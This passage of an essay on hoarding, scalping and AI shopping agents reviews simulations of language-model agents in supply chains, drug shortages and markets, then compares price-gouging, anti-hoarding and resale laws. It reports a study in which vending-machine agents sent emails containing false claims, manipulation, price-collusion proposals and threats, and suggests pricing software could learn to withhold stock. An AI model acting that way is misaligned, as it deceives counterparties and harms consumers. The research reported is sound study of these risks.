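Suppose several resellers already own the 1,000 units, and one of them holds a single unit back. Supply falls by 0.1%, and for a good this essential, the price rises by about 1%. The reseller loses one sale but earns 1% more on everything else it sells, so holding back is profitable once it owns more than about 100 units, a tenth of the stock. For a good whose buyers cut their purchases by 1% for each 1% price rise, a reseller would have to own nearly all the stock to profit this way.

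Three resellers who each held a third of the stock would all do better by keeping some off the market, even if they had never been in contact. Software that sets prices and quantities by trial and error could learn to withhold stock without anyone telling it to. With thirty resellers, each would do best to sell everything immediately, before the others did. More resellers therefore make an unplanned corner less likely, unless they all expect the price to keep rising, which gives each a reason to wait.

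That expectation spread in the rice market, and it can do so without concentrated holdings. Household agents that build up reserves in response to the same news could take a lot of stock off the shelves in the same way. Their users would want to eat the food, though, so no holder would be dictating a price. Simulated AI traders can also cause crashes without coordinating, as the next section explains.

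The law would be hard to apply to the case of three resellers. In the silver litigation, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York explained in *Minpeco, S.A. v. Hunt* that antitrust law adds up separate traders' market shares only if someone proves that they acted jointly. The judge ruled that two people were not conspirators merely because they had traded silver in parallel with the Hunts. Resellers who happened to rent the same software could make the same argument, and a plaintiff would have to show that sharing it amounted to acting together.

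## How AI agents behave in experiments on scarce supply

Nobody has yet observed AI agents shopping for real households during a real shortage of food, fuel or medicine. Researchers have instead put language models in charge of simulated supply chains, drug purchases, share portfolios, vending machines and shopping trips, mostly on behalf of businesses rather than households. These experiments are still the best available evidence on whether language models order too much when supply looks uncertain, and whether many of them do so at the same time.

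### Why buyers order more than they need

In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow as they move up the supply chain. Amar (2026) recounts in *MANGO Arena* that Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang traced the effect in 1997 to four causes: firms forecast from the orders they receive, order in large batches, respond to price changes, and inflate their orders when they expect rationing.

Order inflation matters most in a shortage. Suppose ten pharmacies each need 100 boxes of an antibiotic, and the wholesaler has only 800, which it divides in proportion to their orders. If all ten order what they need, each gets 80. If one orders 129 while the others order 100, it gets 100 and the others get 78 each. If the other nine reason the same way, all ten order 129 and each gets 80 again, so a pharmacy has to order 165 to get 100. After one more round, it has to order 213.

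Each step is a sensible response to the others, but none of them increases the supply. The wholesaler soon has orders for more than 2,000 boxes when patients need 1,000. A factory that expands to meet those orders will lose the extra ones as soon as supply recovers and the pharmacies go back to ordering 100. An AI shopper could do something similar by ordering formula from five shops and cancelling four of the orders, which would take a person much of an evening.

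People also over-order for the simpler reason that they tend to forget what is already on its way. For example, a household sees an empty cupboard on Tuesday and reorders what it ordered on Monday. Researchers study this with the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each player decides only how much to order every week, and goods take about two weeks to arrive. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) reports that players in John Sterman's 1989 experiment gave goods on the way only 34% of the weight they gave to stock on hand.

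### Language models in the Beer Game

The best AI teams play this game better than students do. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language models and compared them with more than 100 Georgia Tech students. The best setup used the small model Qwen-3 4B with tuned prompts, shared data and order limits, and cut average costs by up to 80% over 30 games. Without shared information, many older models ran up about ten times the students' costs, and their totals varied by 13% to 46% of the mean between identical games.

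One of the limits was a fixed budget, which curbs panic buying because an agent that has run out of stock can't pay for a huge order. A family's grocery budget does the same, though it restrains poorer households much more than richer ones.

*MANGO Arena* added a disruption to half its games, in which a fire destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three periods. Four agents each ran one company, from a retailer up to the supplier, for 12 periods. Customers bought 12 units a period, give or take 3. Amar tested three small models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna) on three demand sequences, each with and without the fire, which gave 288 decisions per model.

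The bullwhip ratio divides the variance of a company's orders by the variance of customer demand, so a company whose orders match customer demand scores 1. The AI retailers scored between 7 and 25, compared with 6 to 7 for a standard rule that tops stock up to a target. The models' ratios at the supplier ranged from 13 to 179.

The main cause was batching. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then ordered in batches. One Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, although placing an order cost nothing extra and it could have ordered about 12 every time. Household agents that reorder in batches would do little harm if they ordered on different days.

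The agents could also post public messages. A keyword filter flagged five of these as possible hoarding, but Amar read them and found them all harmless. In one, a supplier explained that it was slowing production. This is only weak evidence that AI agents don't hoard, because the agents knew that the game recorded rule-breaking, and the fire barely affected customers. The models filled at least 94% of customer orders in every game, so no retailer had to compete for scarce goods as the ten pharmacies did.

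The exact ratios are also unreliable. When Amar reran Luna's games with the same demand and the same fire, one supplier's ratio went from 8 to 134. A small difference in an early order can grow at every later step, and three demand sequences are too few to average this out. In the first round, the software also counted 22 failed calls to DeepSeek as decisions to order nothing. Amar fixed this and published both rounds.

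*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also reports a bullwhip effect in teams of identical models, but their orders were much steadier than those of human players. Sharing information made the orders steadier still.

### A typhoon warning

Joo and colleagues tested larger models with a threat that might not come true, which is closer to how people hear about a coming shortage. Their supply chain ran from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. Customers bought four units a day on average. On day 11, every company received a warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port for three days. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%, and on day 16 the port announced whether it would close.

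The importer would lose about 12 units of supply in a closure (three days at four a day), so a 50% chance of closure suggests a reserve of about 6. Under the best fixed rule that Joo and colleagues tried, only the importer held a reserve, and it was half that size, because stock costs money to keep and the storm may miss.

The table shows how many extra units the whole chain ordered before the announcement when the storm was heading for the port, and how much the warning changed the average cost of a run. For the fixed rule in normal weather, the average cost was about 590.

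| Who placed the orders | Extra units ordered | Change in cost from the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule with the 6-unit reserve | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 |

Terra responded about as strongly as the fixed rule, and the other three ordered roughly two to four times as much. The warning made every AI chain more expensive on average, but there were only ten demand sequences, so the losses for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. None of the four gained from the warning on average, even when the port really closed.

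The retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although none of their goods came directly through the port. This drew goods away from the importer just before it needed them. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler ordered so much that the importer's backlog tripled. Sonnet's importer also ordered more while the port was shut and nothing could arrive. Joo and colleagues compare this competition for stock to the order inflation that Lee and his coauthors traced to rationing, although here a forecast was enough to start it.

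In normal weather, all four models ordered more steadily than customers bought, with bullwhip ratios below 1 at every company. These ratios are much lower than those in *MANGO Arena*, and larger models may explain some of the difference. But demand in the typhoon game swung between 0 and 8 units a day, and uneven orders produce a much smaller ratio when demand is also uneven.

Joo and colleagues told every agent to minimize the cost of the whole supply chain. A household's agent would have no such instruction and no reason to leave formula for other families, so it might well react more strongly to a hurricane warning than these agents did. Households also can't lose much by overstocking tinned food, so they gain less from restraint than an importer does.

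### A simulated drug shortage

Only one of these experiments involves an essential good. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulates the US market for a medically necessary drug. One agent plays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), another buys for a group of healthcare providers, and the others run competing manufacturers. In any period, a factory may lose part of its capacity. The FDA agent then decides whether to announce a shortage, and the buyer decides how much to order without knowing how long the disruption will last. The buyer pays to store each unused dose and pays a penalty for each dose that patients need but don't get.

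Cui and colleagues compared a regulator that reacts to shortages with one that issues alerts in advance. The advance alerts made the buyer stockpile more and did less to resolve the shortage. Joo and colleagues, summarizing this result, report that stockpiling more than doubled while total supply stayed largely the same.

A warning is supposed to prompt manufacturers to expand, but in this simulation new capacity takes a period to arrive, and each manufacturer worries that its rivals will expand too. Buyers, meanwhile, can increase their orders at once. Capacity also grows more slowly than orders outside the simulation. In 2009, two major makers of the anesthetic propofol stopped production, and the remaining supplier couldn't scale up enough to prevent a national shortage.

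However, the simulation has only one buyer, so its stockpiling can't deprive another hospital of a dose, and the race between the ten pharmacies can't occur. Cui and colleagues also told the buyer to put patient safety first and consider the risk of running out, which explains part of its caution. Parents would probably give their agents similar instructions.

### One headline, hundreds of agents

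In these supply chains, a few agents respond to each other's orders. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied what happens when hundreds of agents respond to the same news. They first gave three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) an account with 300 shares and asked each for one order. When the account's feed contained one unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold in every case. They nearly always sold all their shares.

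Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 simulated agents with these measured habits into a market for one $100 share. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, and other investors bought whenever the price fell below $100. They counted a price fall of at least 5% as a crash. The headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

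The price fell sharply because the agents sold quickly. The same market could absorb a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes with a price fall of only 2.6%. Four hundred agents, which together held the same number of shares, sold within about four minutes of the headline, and the price fell by nearly 10%.

Several changes made a crash less likely with 200 agents, but most of them failed with 400.

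| Change to the simulation | Runs that crashed, 200 agents | Runs that crashed, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 100% |
| Each agent keeps its own schedule, deciding every 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four | 0% | 100% |
| The headline reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| The agents use a mix of the three models | 92% | 100% |
| The agents act for five different types of investor | 4% | 100% |

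Giving the agents separate schedules helped most, but with 600 agents the market still crashed in 97% of runs. Staggering raises the number of agents needed to cause a crash but does not eliminate the risk.

Most of these agents followed probabilities measured beforehand instead of making fresh decisions. To test this shortcut, Wang and Saxena had Luna make live decisions in about 10,000 calls, and the market crashed just as often.

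Agents shopping in a shortage would be buying rather than selling, and a shop that keeps its price fixed would run out of stock instead of seeing its price jump. Staggered schedules would probably help a shop less than they help a stock market, because a few extra minutes bring more investors who are ready to buy shares. But a shop with one delivery a day has the same number of packs to sell whether the agents arrive within four minutes or over an hour.

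The most effective protections in the simulation did not depend on the model's judgment. When Wang and Saxena froze the agents' orders after a sharp price fall, the average price drop after the headline shrank from 9.6% to 1.1%. Requiring a second source before an agent could act on news removed the headline's effect. The second-source requirement would be weaker against a false rumor of a shortage, because the first few hundred buyers could empty the shelf and make the rumor true.

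Models can sometimes hold off on acting on unconfirmed news without an outside check. Wang and Saxena also replayed real hoaxes, including a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon and a 2013 tweet from a hacked news account. On those two hoaxes, Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually because the news was unconfirmed. DeepSeek and Gemini each sold in at least 90% of their decisions.

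### How much alike the agents are

A shop can plan for 1,000 customers because they don't all want the same thing on the same day. Suppose 1,000 households' agents each buy a spare pack one day in ten, an average of 100 packs a day. If the agents decide independently, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is about 9.5 packs, and a shop with 130 spare packs almost never runs out.

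If the decisions of every pair of agents have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation becomes

√(1000 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 + 999ρ))

With ρ at only 0.1, this is about 95 packs. The agents still buy 100 spare packs a day on average, but the shop now often runs out.

Language models can make very similar forecasts. Wang and Saxena cite a measurement in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, n forecasters are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ρ is about 0.68. AI shoppers' orders should be less alike than these forecasts because households have different supplies at home and different budgets. Still, in the Black Friday week that Forter tracked, Muse alone placed 53% of agents' orders.

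Using models from different companies may not help much. In the trading simulation, mixing three models left the crash rate with 200 agents at 92%, because all three sold in response to the headline. When the agents acted for different kinds of investors, the rate fell to 4%, because the agents for long-term savers did not sell. Differences between users' instructions therefore seem to matter more than differences between apps, but in a shortage of infant formula, most parents would give nearly the same instructions.

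### Bargaining when stock runs low

AI agents will also sell goods and negotiate over them. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year. The emails came from 20 runs and 13 models. An AI judge labeled 12.6% of them as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, a manipulation, a proposal to collude or a threat.

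Agents whose stock was in the lowest quarter for their run had 1.58 times the odds of sending such an email. If the usual rate is 12%, that would raise it to about 18%. When two other models judged the emails, the odds ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31, and both results were consistent with no effect. Counting only the emails that all three judges flagged, the odds ratio was 1.10, which would raise 12% to 13%. Li and colleagues report an association and do not claim that low stock caused the behavior.

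About two-thirds of the flagged emails contained false claims, mostly about payments or deliveries that had supposedly happened. Some of these may be lies, but agents that keep poor records over a simulated year would also make false claims. Where the agents' reasoning was available, it confirmed a bad intention in only 15% of flagged cases.

About a fifth of the flagged emails, roughly 70, proposed or hinted at coordinating prices. In one, an agent suggested that rivals all charge $3.00 for water. The agents' instructions did not mention collusion. In *MANGO Arena*, where the rules banned side payments and agents knew that the game recorded violations, no agent proposed a side payment. The two games differ in too many ways to attribute this result to the rule alone, but the comparison suggests that resellers' software might propose keeping prices high without being told to.

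AI traders may also leave wanted goods unsold. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each know only their own limit price, and the market clears at $2.00 with six units sold. Smith's human traders got close to this outcome within five rounds.

Struski and colleagues ran the experiment ten times with each of three models. Agents running GPT-5.4 averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades a round because they kept improving their offers by a cent at a time and often ran out of turns before agreeing. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did best, achieving 91% of the possible gains in the last round, but its prices still varied about three times as much as the human traders'. The experiment had no shortage, but if agents haggled like this over scarce medicine, some of it could go unsold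 while people willing to pay the price went without.

### Popular products and first offers

A product can also run out because too many agents choose it. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues at Columbia and other institutions built a mock online shop. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to pick one of eight products in a category for a typical person. Each model did this 1,000 times per category, with the products in random positions.

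The agents often concentrated their choices on a few products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same fitness watch 45% of the time, and the agents never chose some brands of stapler. A model update could also suddenly shift demand between products. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row of the page to the top row.

If agents shopped for formula this way, one brand could sell out while the others stayed in stock. Suppose a shop has 125 packs of each of eight brands for 1,000 households, each needing one pack, and 300 of the households use the same AI shopper. If it picks one brand 45% of the time, the agents alone would order 135 packs of it, more than the shop has. Most families could switch brands, but a baby with a milk allergy may need that one.

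Allouah and colleagues put labels such as "Only 3 Remaining" on random products. The labels had no clear effect on two of the models but made Gemini less likely to choose the product, lowering a 10% chance to about 7%. The agents could buy only one item and had no instruction to keep a household supplied, so a low-stock label gave them no reason to buy more. The results therefore don't show whether AI shoppers would ignore signs of scarcity in a real shortage.

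Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found that customers' agents strongly preferred the first offer they received in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from Microsoft. The agents looked for a restaurant meal or a contractor, messaged the businesses' agents and accepted an offer. In five runs per model, they took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. Answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

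The experiment used 2025 models, and newer ones may wait longer to compare offers. If they don't, a reseller whose software replies within a second could win customers from a pharmacy that replies in ten, perhaps even at a higher price. In a shortage, taking the first offer could be the right choice for the customer, because waiting to compare might mean getting nothing. The experiment didn't test this, since its restaurants never ran out of food.

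## Price-gouging laws, resale bans and anti-hoarding orders

In most US states, a pharmacy that sold infant formula for $20 last week can't charge $57 for it the day after a hurricane, even if $57 is now the market-clearing price. Price-gouging laws restrict price increases on listed goods during a declared emergency. They hold down the price scalpers pay and, at least on paper, the price they can charge.

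No federal law explicitly prohibits price gouging (LexBlog), so the rules vary by state. Chakraborti and Roberts (2021), in *How Price-Gouging Regulation Undermined COVID-19 Mitigation*, counted 42 states with price-gouging rules in force between February and April 2020. Thirty-four had them before the pandemic, and eight adopted them after declaring an emergency.

### California and New York

Helveston (2024) sorts the state laws by the goods they cover, how they define gouging, what triggers them, who enforces them and what defenses they allow. California and New York differ on nearly all of these points. The table draws on GovBuddy's *SB 1365* (2026), which reproduces California's statute as amended in September 2026, and on the New York State Senate's *Price gouging*.

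| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The president, the governor, or a county or city declares an emergency | Severe weather, a strike, war, a drug shortage or another listed event disrupts the market |
| Duration | 30 days for most goods, renewable | As long as the disruption lasts |
| Goods | Food and other consumer goods, medicines, emergency supplies, fuel, housing and more | Goods and services "vital and necessary" for health, safety and welfare |
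| Limit | 10% above the seller's own earlier price | No "unconscionably excessive" price |
| Who is bound | Any person or business that sells or offers to sell | Everyone in the chain of distribution, from manufacturer to shop |
| Main penalty | Up to a year in jail, a $10,000 fine, or both | Up to $25,000 per violation or three times the receipts, whichever is greater |

California sellers can also face civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and have to refund the excess, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *Price Gouging*.

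Suppose a pharmacy buys a box of children's painkiller for $6 and sells it for $10. If demand jumps but the wholesaler's price doesn't, the pharmacy can charge up to $11 in California. In New York it could perhaps charge $12 or $13, but a judge would decide afterwards whether there was a "gross disparity" with the earlier price or with nearby shops' prices. If the wholesaler's price rises to $12, the pharmacy can pass on the extra $6 in California and charge up to $16. New York lets it keep its earlier profit margin, but the statute doesn't specify whether that means $4 a box, which would allow a price of $16, or 40% of the price, which would allow $20.

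New York's test is harder to evade than a fixed cap, but a cap is easier to follow, especially for a shop whose software sets its prices, because a programmer can write "no more than 10%" into the code.

California also limits sellers who began offering an item only after the emergency began. They can charge up to 50% more than the item cost them, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *FAQs on Price Gouging*. A reseller who buys a tub of formula for $20 can charge about $30, while an online shop that was already selling the same tub for $22 can charge only $24.20.

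When a price-gouging law takes effect matters as much as the limits it sets. New York's law covers any drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publicly reports as in shortage, and on the most natural reading this requires no declaration by the governor. California's law covers prescription and nonprescription medicines but applies only after an emergency declaration. A factory closure in another state might therefore cause drug shortages in California without triggering the law.

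### Should the price be allowed to rise?

After Hurricane Wilma hit Miami in 2005, a local man drove to North Carolina, bought portable generators for about $300 and $500 each, and sold them in Miami for roughly double. Florida's attorney general sued him. In *Price Gouging and the COVID-19 Crisis*, Salinger (2020) uses this case to make the main economic argument against price-gouging laws, that high prices bring in supplies. The man's trip gave Miami more generators, and the lawsuit may have discouraged others from making similar trips.

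California's 50% rule would have let him charge $450 and $750, which might have been enough to make the drive worthwhile. A higher price does less to relieve a shortage of goods that nobody has nearby, such as formula after a factory closes.

Salinger's other main argument is that high prices discourage hoarding, because people take less when each extra unit costs more. This applies to formula as well as generators. Two spare tubs of formula cost $44 at $22 each and $114 at $57 each, and many parents would leave them for someone else at the higher price.

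The first argument for price-gouging laws is fairness. Salinger cites a telephone survey by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler in which 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 during a snowstorm. But most people don't seem to want a cap as tight as California's. *The Price of Fairness* (Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley, 2023) found that people tolerate larger increases than most state laws allow, and are even more tolerant if they have first considered a very large increase, or if the seller apologizes or gives a public-spirited reason. This suggests that the public objects more to sellers taking advantage of people than to any particular percentage increase.

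Price increases on necessities also hurt the poor most. In Salinger's example, two households earn $40,000 and $60,000 and each spends $20,000 a year on food. A 10% rise in food prices takes a tenth of the poorer household's remaining income and a twentieth of the richer one's. The effect can be worse with medicine. In 2020 a wealthy person who hoped that hydroxychloroquine would treat COVID-19 could have outbid a lupus patient who needed the drug.

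Salinger proposes letting prices rise and giving people money. Congress sent payments fairly quickly in 2020, at $1,200 per adult below an income threshold. But Salinger concedes that there may be no practical way to send money after a hurricane, when only the people in one area need help.

A third argument concerns trust. Many shops hold prices down voluntarily because customers remember price increases. After the 2005 hurricanes, branded gasoline, which normally costs more than unbranded, sold for less. Salinger argues that this doesn't justify a law, since a shop that values its reputation will hold prices down without one. That is right about such shops, but a reseller with a two-day-old account has no reputation to lose.

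Salinger's most persuasive point is that goods are still scarce under a price cap, and they go to whoever reaches the store first, who may take more than they need. In the earlier example, supply of an essential good that normally sells 1,000 units at $20 has fallen to 900 units.

| Price | Households that want a unit | Find the shelf empty | Put off by the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (no change) | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
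| $22 (California's cap for existing sellers) | 991 | 91 | 9 |
| $30 (its cap for a newcomer who paid $20) | 960 | 60 | 40 |
| $57 (market-clearing) | 900 | 0 | 100 |

A hundred households go without in every row. The price determines how many miss out because they were slow and how many because they were poor or needed the good less. A price cap protects the poor only to the extent that they are no slower to buy than everyone else, and purchasing software could change their relative speed.

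### Searches for sanitizer in 2020

Economists had an unusual chance to test these arguments during the pandemic, because every state declared an emergency within a few weeks but eight had no price-gouging rule. In *Learning to Hoard*, Chakraborti and Roberts (2021) used Google data on shopping searches for hand sanitizer and toilet paper in all 50 states from January 22 to May 3, 2020. They compared the change in searches after a state's law took effect with the change in states without one.

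Searches for sanitizer rose about 60% more in states with long-standing price-gouging laws than in states with none, and about 48% more in states that introduced new rules during the pandemic. After Chakraborti and Roberts adjusted for cases, deaths, travel and lockdowns, the differences shrank to 39% and 34%. For toilet paper, the adjusted difference was 45% for long-standing laws and 26% for new ones, though the 26% could have been chance. They found no clear difference in searches for webcams, which people were also rushing to buy but which the laws didn't cover.

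They suggest that people who have lived through capped prices before expect empty shelves and stock up sooner, which would explain why the older laws had the larger effect. But the evidence that the older laws had a larger effect is thin. The plausible range for the first sanitizer estimate is 23% to 110% with older laws and 11% to 99% with new ones, so the ranges overlap almost entirely. When they assumed that all the laws had started on March 20, one version of the test showed a slightly larger effect for the new laws.

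Chakraborti and Roberts use data on searches, not on purchases, prices or stock. They infer shortages from the searches, and hoarding from the difference between old and new laws. Someone who searches for "hand sanitizer in stock" may be hoarding or may have run out. The eight comparison states are also unusual, since they include Wyoming, the Dakotas and Nebraska but no large northeastern or Pacific state.

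Among states with Republican governors, one of the study's own checks also shows a significant rise in webcam searches where new price rules took effect. Price-gouging law can't explain that rise, so something else about those states may have raised the sanitizer figures too.

The evidence on fuel is more direct. Chakraborti and Roberts cite a study by Timothy Beatty, Gabriel Lade and Jay Shimshack of individual filling stations during hurricanes in Florida and Louisiana, which found little price gouging but some signs of shortages consistent with the price limits. Another study they cite estimated that price caps would have added $1.5–2.9 billion to the economic damage in the two months after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita. Because those caps were hypothetical, the estimate depends on the assumptions used to calculate it.

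### Counting phones in shops

In a working paper on COVID-19, Chakraborti and Roberts argued that price-gouging laws caused deaths. They reasoned that if price caps empty the shelves, people visit more shops and meet more people.

They used smartphone locations to count, for each state and day, how many other phones the average phone came near in shops and other commercial places. They divided this index by population density and compared states as before. After a law took effect, the index was about 3.3 higher than it would otherwise have been. The increase was smaller for the richest quarter of households, who could more easily order online or pay for delivery.

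A second calculation linked predicted contacts to later deaths and attributed at least 12 extra deaths a day to the law in an average state, about a quarter of the total at the time. Nobody traced any infections to people searching for scarce goods. According to the abstract, shortages "presumably" drove the extra contacts, and the estimate of deaths depends on two further statistical steps.

Dividing by density creates a more basic problem. States without laws are sparsely populated, so over the whole period they averaged 5.5 on this measure, compared with 1.5 for the others. If contacts had halved everywhere from those levels and the laws had done nothing, the measure would have fallen by about 2.8 in the states without laws and by about 0.8 in the rest. The laws would then have appeared to add about 2.0 contacts, more than half the reported effect. The estimates also show no significant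 effect of lockdowns on contacts, which is another reason for caution.

In 2023, Chakraborti and Roberts published a later version that compares counties. According to the Cato Institute's brief *How Price Gouging Regulation Undermined COVID-19 Mitigation*, they again found that the laws were associated with more shop visits and more contacts in shops, enough to outweigh the effect of stay-at-home orders. The brief gives no estimate of deaths. It seems plausible that people drive around more when shelves are empty, but the death figure is too fragile to use.

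None of this research measured who ended up with the sanitizer, so the main benefit that supporters claim for the laws remains untested.

### New sellers on Amazon

Cabral and Xu tracked the prices of masks and hand sanitizer on Amazon in early 2020 and compared three kinds of seller: Amazon itself, sellers that had offered the same product before the pandemic, and newcomers.

Amazon was out of stock most of the time from the middle or end of February, and the continuing sellers ran out in early March. Newcomers kept selling a little longer and charged far more. On average, 3M masks cost 2.7 times their 2019 price over the period. When masks were scarcest, newcomers charged more than continuing sellers by about 1.6 times the 2019 price. For example, if a continuing seller charged $14 for masks that cost $10 in 2019, a newcomer would have charged about $30.

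Cabral and Xu attribute the gap to reputation, since continuing sellers had customers to lose, but they inferred this motive from the prices they observed. Newcomers may also have charged more because they bought their stock later and paid more for it. The data don't show whether they got that stock from factories or by emptying local shops, and only emptying shops would be scalping.

Cabral and Xu propose that a marketplace bar new sellers from charging more than continuing ones. California's rule does nearly the opposite by giving newcomers the higher limit. California's rule makes sense for a seller who trucks in generators from elsewhere, and Cabral and Xu's makes sense for one who clears the shelf at the nearest pharmacy. A website can't easily tell these sellers apart, though a receipt showing where the goods came from would help.

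Marketplaces can enforce such a rule faster than courts can. In March 2020 the attorneys general of 34 states wrote to Amazon and other platforms, urging them to crack down, and on March 23 Amazon announced that it had automated systems to remove unfairly priced items. But large price increases had been visible on the site since mid-January. Late enforcement can also leave goods in storage after resellers have bought them from shops. The *New York Times* reported in March on a man with 17,000 bottles of hand sanitizer and nowhere to sell them after the crackdown.

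### The federal anti-hoarding order

A price-gouging law has no effect on a hoarder who isn't selling. In March 2020 the US government invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that makes it a crime to accumulate designated scarce materials beyond the "reasonable demands of business, personal, or home consumption" or in order to resell them above prevailing market prices. The penalty is up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both.

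President Trump's Executive Order 13910, signed on March 23, 2020, let the Department of Health and Human Services decide which goods the ban on hoarding covered. Two days later the department listed masks and respirators, ventilators, gloves, gowns, some disinfecting products and drugs containing chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine. Food, infant formula and toilet paper were not on the list. Attorney General William Barr said that people with a lot of toilet paper at home had nothing to worry about, unlike people with warehouses full of masks.

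The government could also take the goods. In early April it gave medical workers in New York and New Jersey about 192,000 respirators that the FBI had found with a suspected hoarder, and said it would pay the owner their pre-pandemic value. In a shortage, this is more useful than a fine because the masks reach people who need them. Later that month, federal prosecutors charged a Long Island shop owner in the first criminal case under the order.

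The Act's wording would be hard to apply to ordinary goods. Once prices have risen across the market, a reseller who charges $57 when everyone charges $57 is not above "prevailing market prices." The first test avoids this problem but sets no number for a reasonable amount. Two spare tubs of formula are surely reasonable and 500 surely are not, but a six-month supply for one baby could be judged either way.

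### Japan's bans on reselling masks and rice

Japan has instead banned resale at a profit. Its law dates from the 1973 oil crisis, when rumors of a paper shortage sent crowds to buy toilet paper. It lets the cabinet restrict trade in essential goods when their supply is in danger. From March 15, 2020, the cabinet made it illegal for anyone who bought masks from a shop to resell them for more than they paid. The maximum penalty was a year in prison or a fine of 1 million yen. The government extended the ban to alcohol-based sanitizers in May and ended it in late August.

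Japan used the same law for rice in 2025. Supermarket prices had roughly doubled in a year, to more than 4,000 yen for a 5-kilogram bag, and the government was releasing rice from its emergency reserves to shops that sold it for about 2,000 yen. Resellers could therefore make up to 2,000 yen a bag. A resale ban took effect on June 23 and covered all rice bought from shops, including ordinary brands.

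These bans leave the shop free to set its price and remove only the resale profit. A Japanese shop could legally raise the price of the essential good in the table to $40, and only 33 households would then find the shelf empty. At an American shop under California's price cap, 91 would. But a ban on any markup also stops useful resellers like the generator seller, who couldn't have covered the cost of his fuel.

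It is hard to know how well the bans worked because prices and resale would probably have fallen somewhat without them. Mask production and imports were growing in spring 2020, and the government was adding cheap rice to the market in 2025. The bans also did not apply to people buying early for their own households.

### Fuel prices in 2026

The war with Iran pushed up fuel prices in 2026, and US price-gouging laws have most often been written for fuel. State Senator Josh Becker said the war had cost Californians more than $3 billion at the pump, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. California's price-gouging law did not help them because nothing had triggered it. The law lists earthquakes, fires, epidemics and "other natural or manmade disaster". A governor might have stretched that last phrase to cover a war abroad, but the California State Senate's *Senators Announce Legislation to Bring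 Down Gas Prices* notes that the law doesn't explicitly mention war.

Some emergency price protections were in force that spring. *Price Gouging*, a list from Cal OES, the state emergency agency, shows one for Los Angeles and five other counties that lasted until June 22 because of storms the previous December. But it rested on the part of the law that limits contractors' prices for repair and cleanup work for 180 days. Limits on fuel prices lapse after 30 days unless officials extend them. Contractors in Los Angeles therefore couldn't raise the price of fixing a roof by more than 10% unless their costs had risen, but filling stations faced no such limit.

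Becker and Senator Ben Allen proposed adding war to the list in SB 493. *California lawmakers seek wartime powers to police gas prices* (Hase, 2026) described a dispute over whether oil companies were exploiting the war or California's fragile fuel market was mostly to blame. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog cited federal data to argue that refiners were raising prices well above their costs.

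SB 493 failed mostly because of rents, not fuel. California's price-gouging statute also limits rents during an emergency, so declaring one for a war would have restricted landlords too. The California Apartment Association organized thousands of messages to lawmakers, and the legislature shelved the bill for the year. SB 1365, signed on September 30, contained a second version of the statute with war as a trigger, but that version could take effect only if SB 493 also passed.

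Even that version would have applied only to goods for which the attorney general found a sufficient link between the war and the price, and only for 30 days at a time. A filling station that only passed on its supplier's increase would still have had a defense, so the effect would have depended mostly on which increases refiners could justify. New York's attorney general would have had a better starting point, because the state's statute already lists war and military action.

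### When the buyer is software

Both statutes restrict sales. If a household's AI agent learns of a hurricane and orders six tubs of formula at the capped price, nobody has broken either law. Ticket law covers buyers who evade a site's controls, but price-gouging law doesn't cover purchases. If the household later sells four of the tubs to neighbors at double the price, it has probably broken California's law, which applies to any "person" who sells.

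A professional reseller is covered from the start. California's rule for newcomers would let someone who bought all 900 units at $20 charge $30 and make about $9,000, compared with more than $33,000 at the market-clearing price. That is still a decent return for one night of automated buying. A Japanese-style ban would reduce the legal profit to zero. Both rules work only if someone sees the sale, which is likely on Amazon and much less likely in a private group chat.

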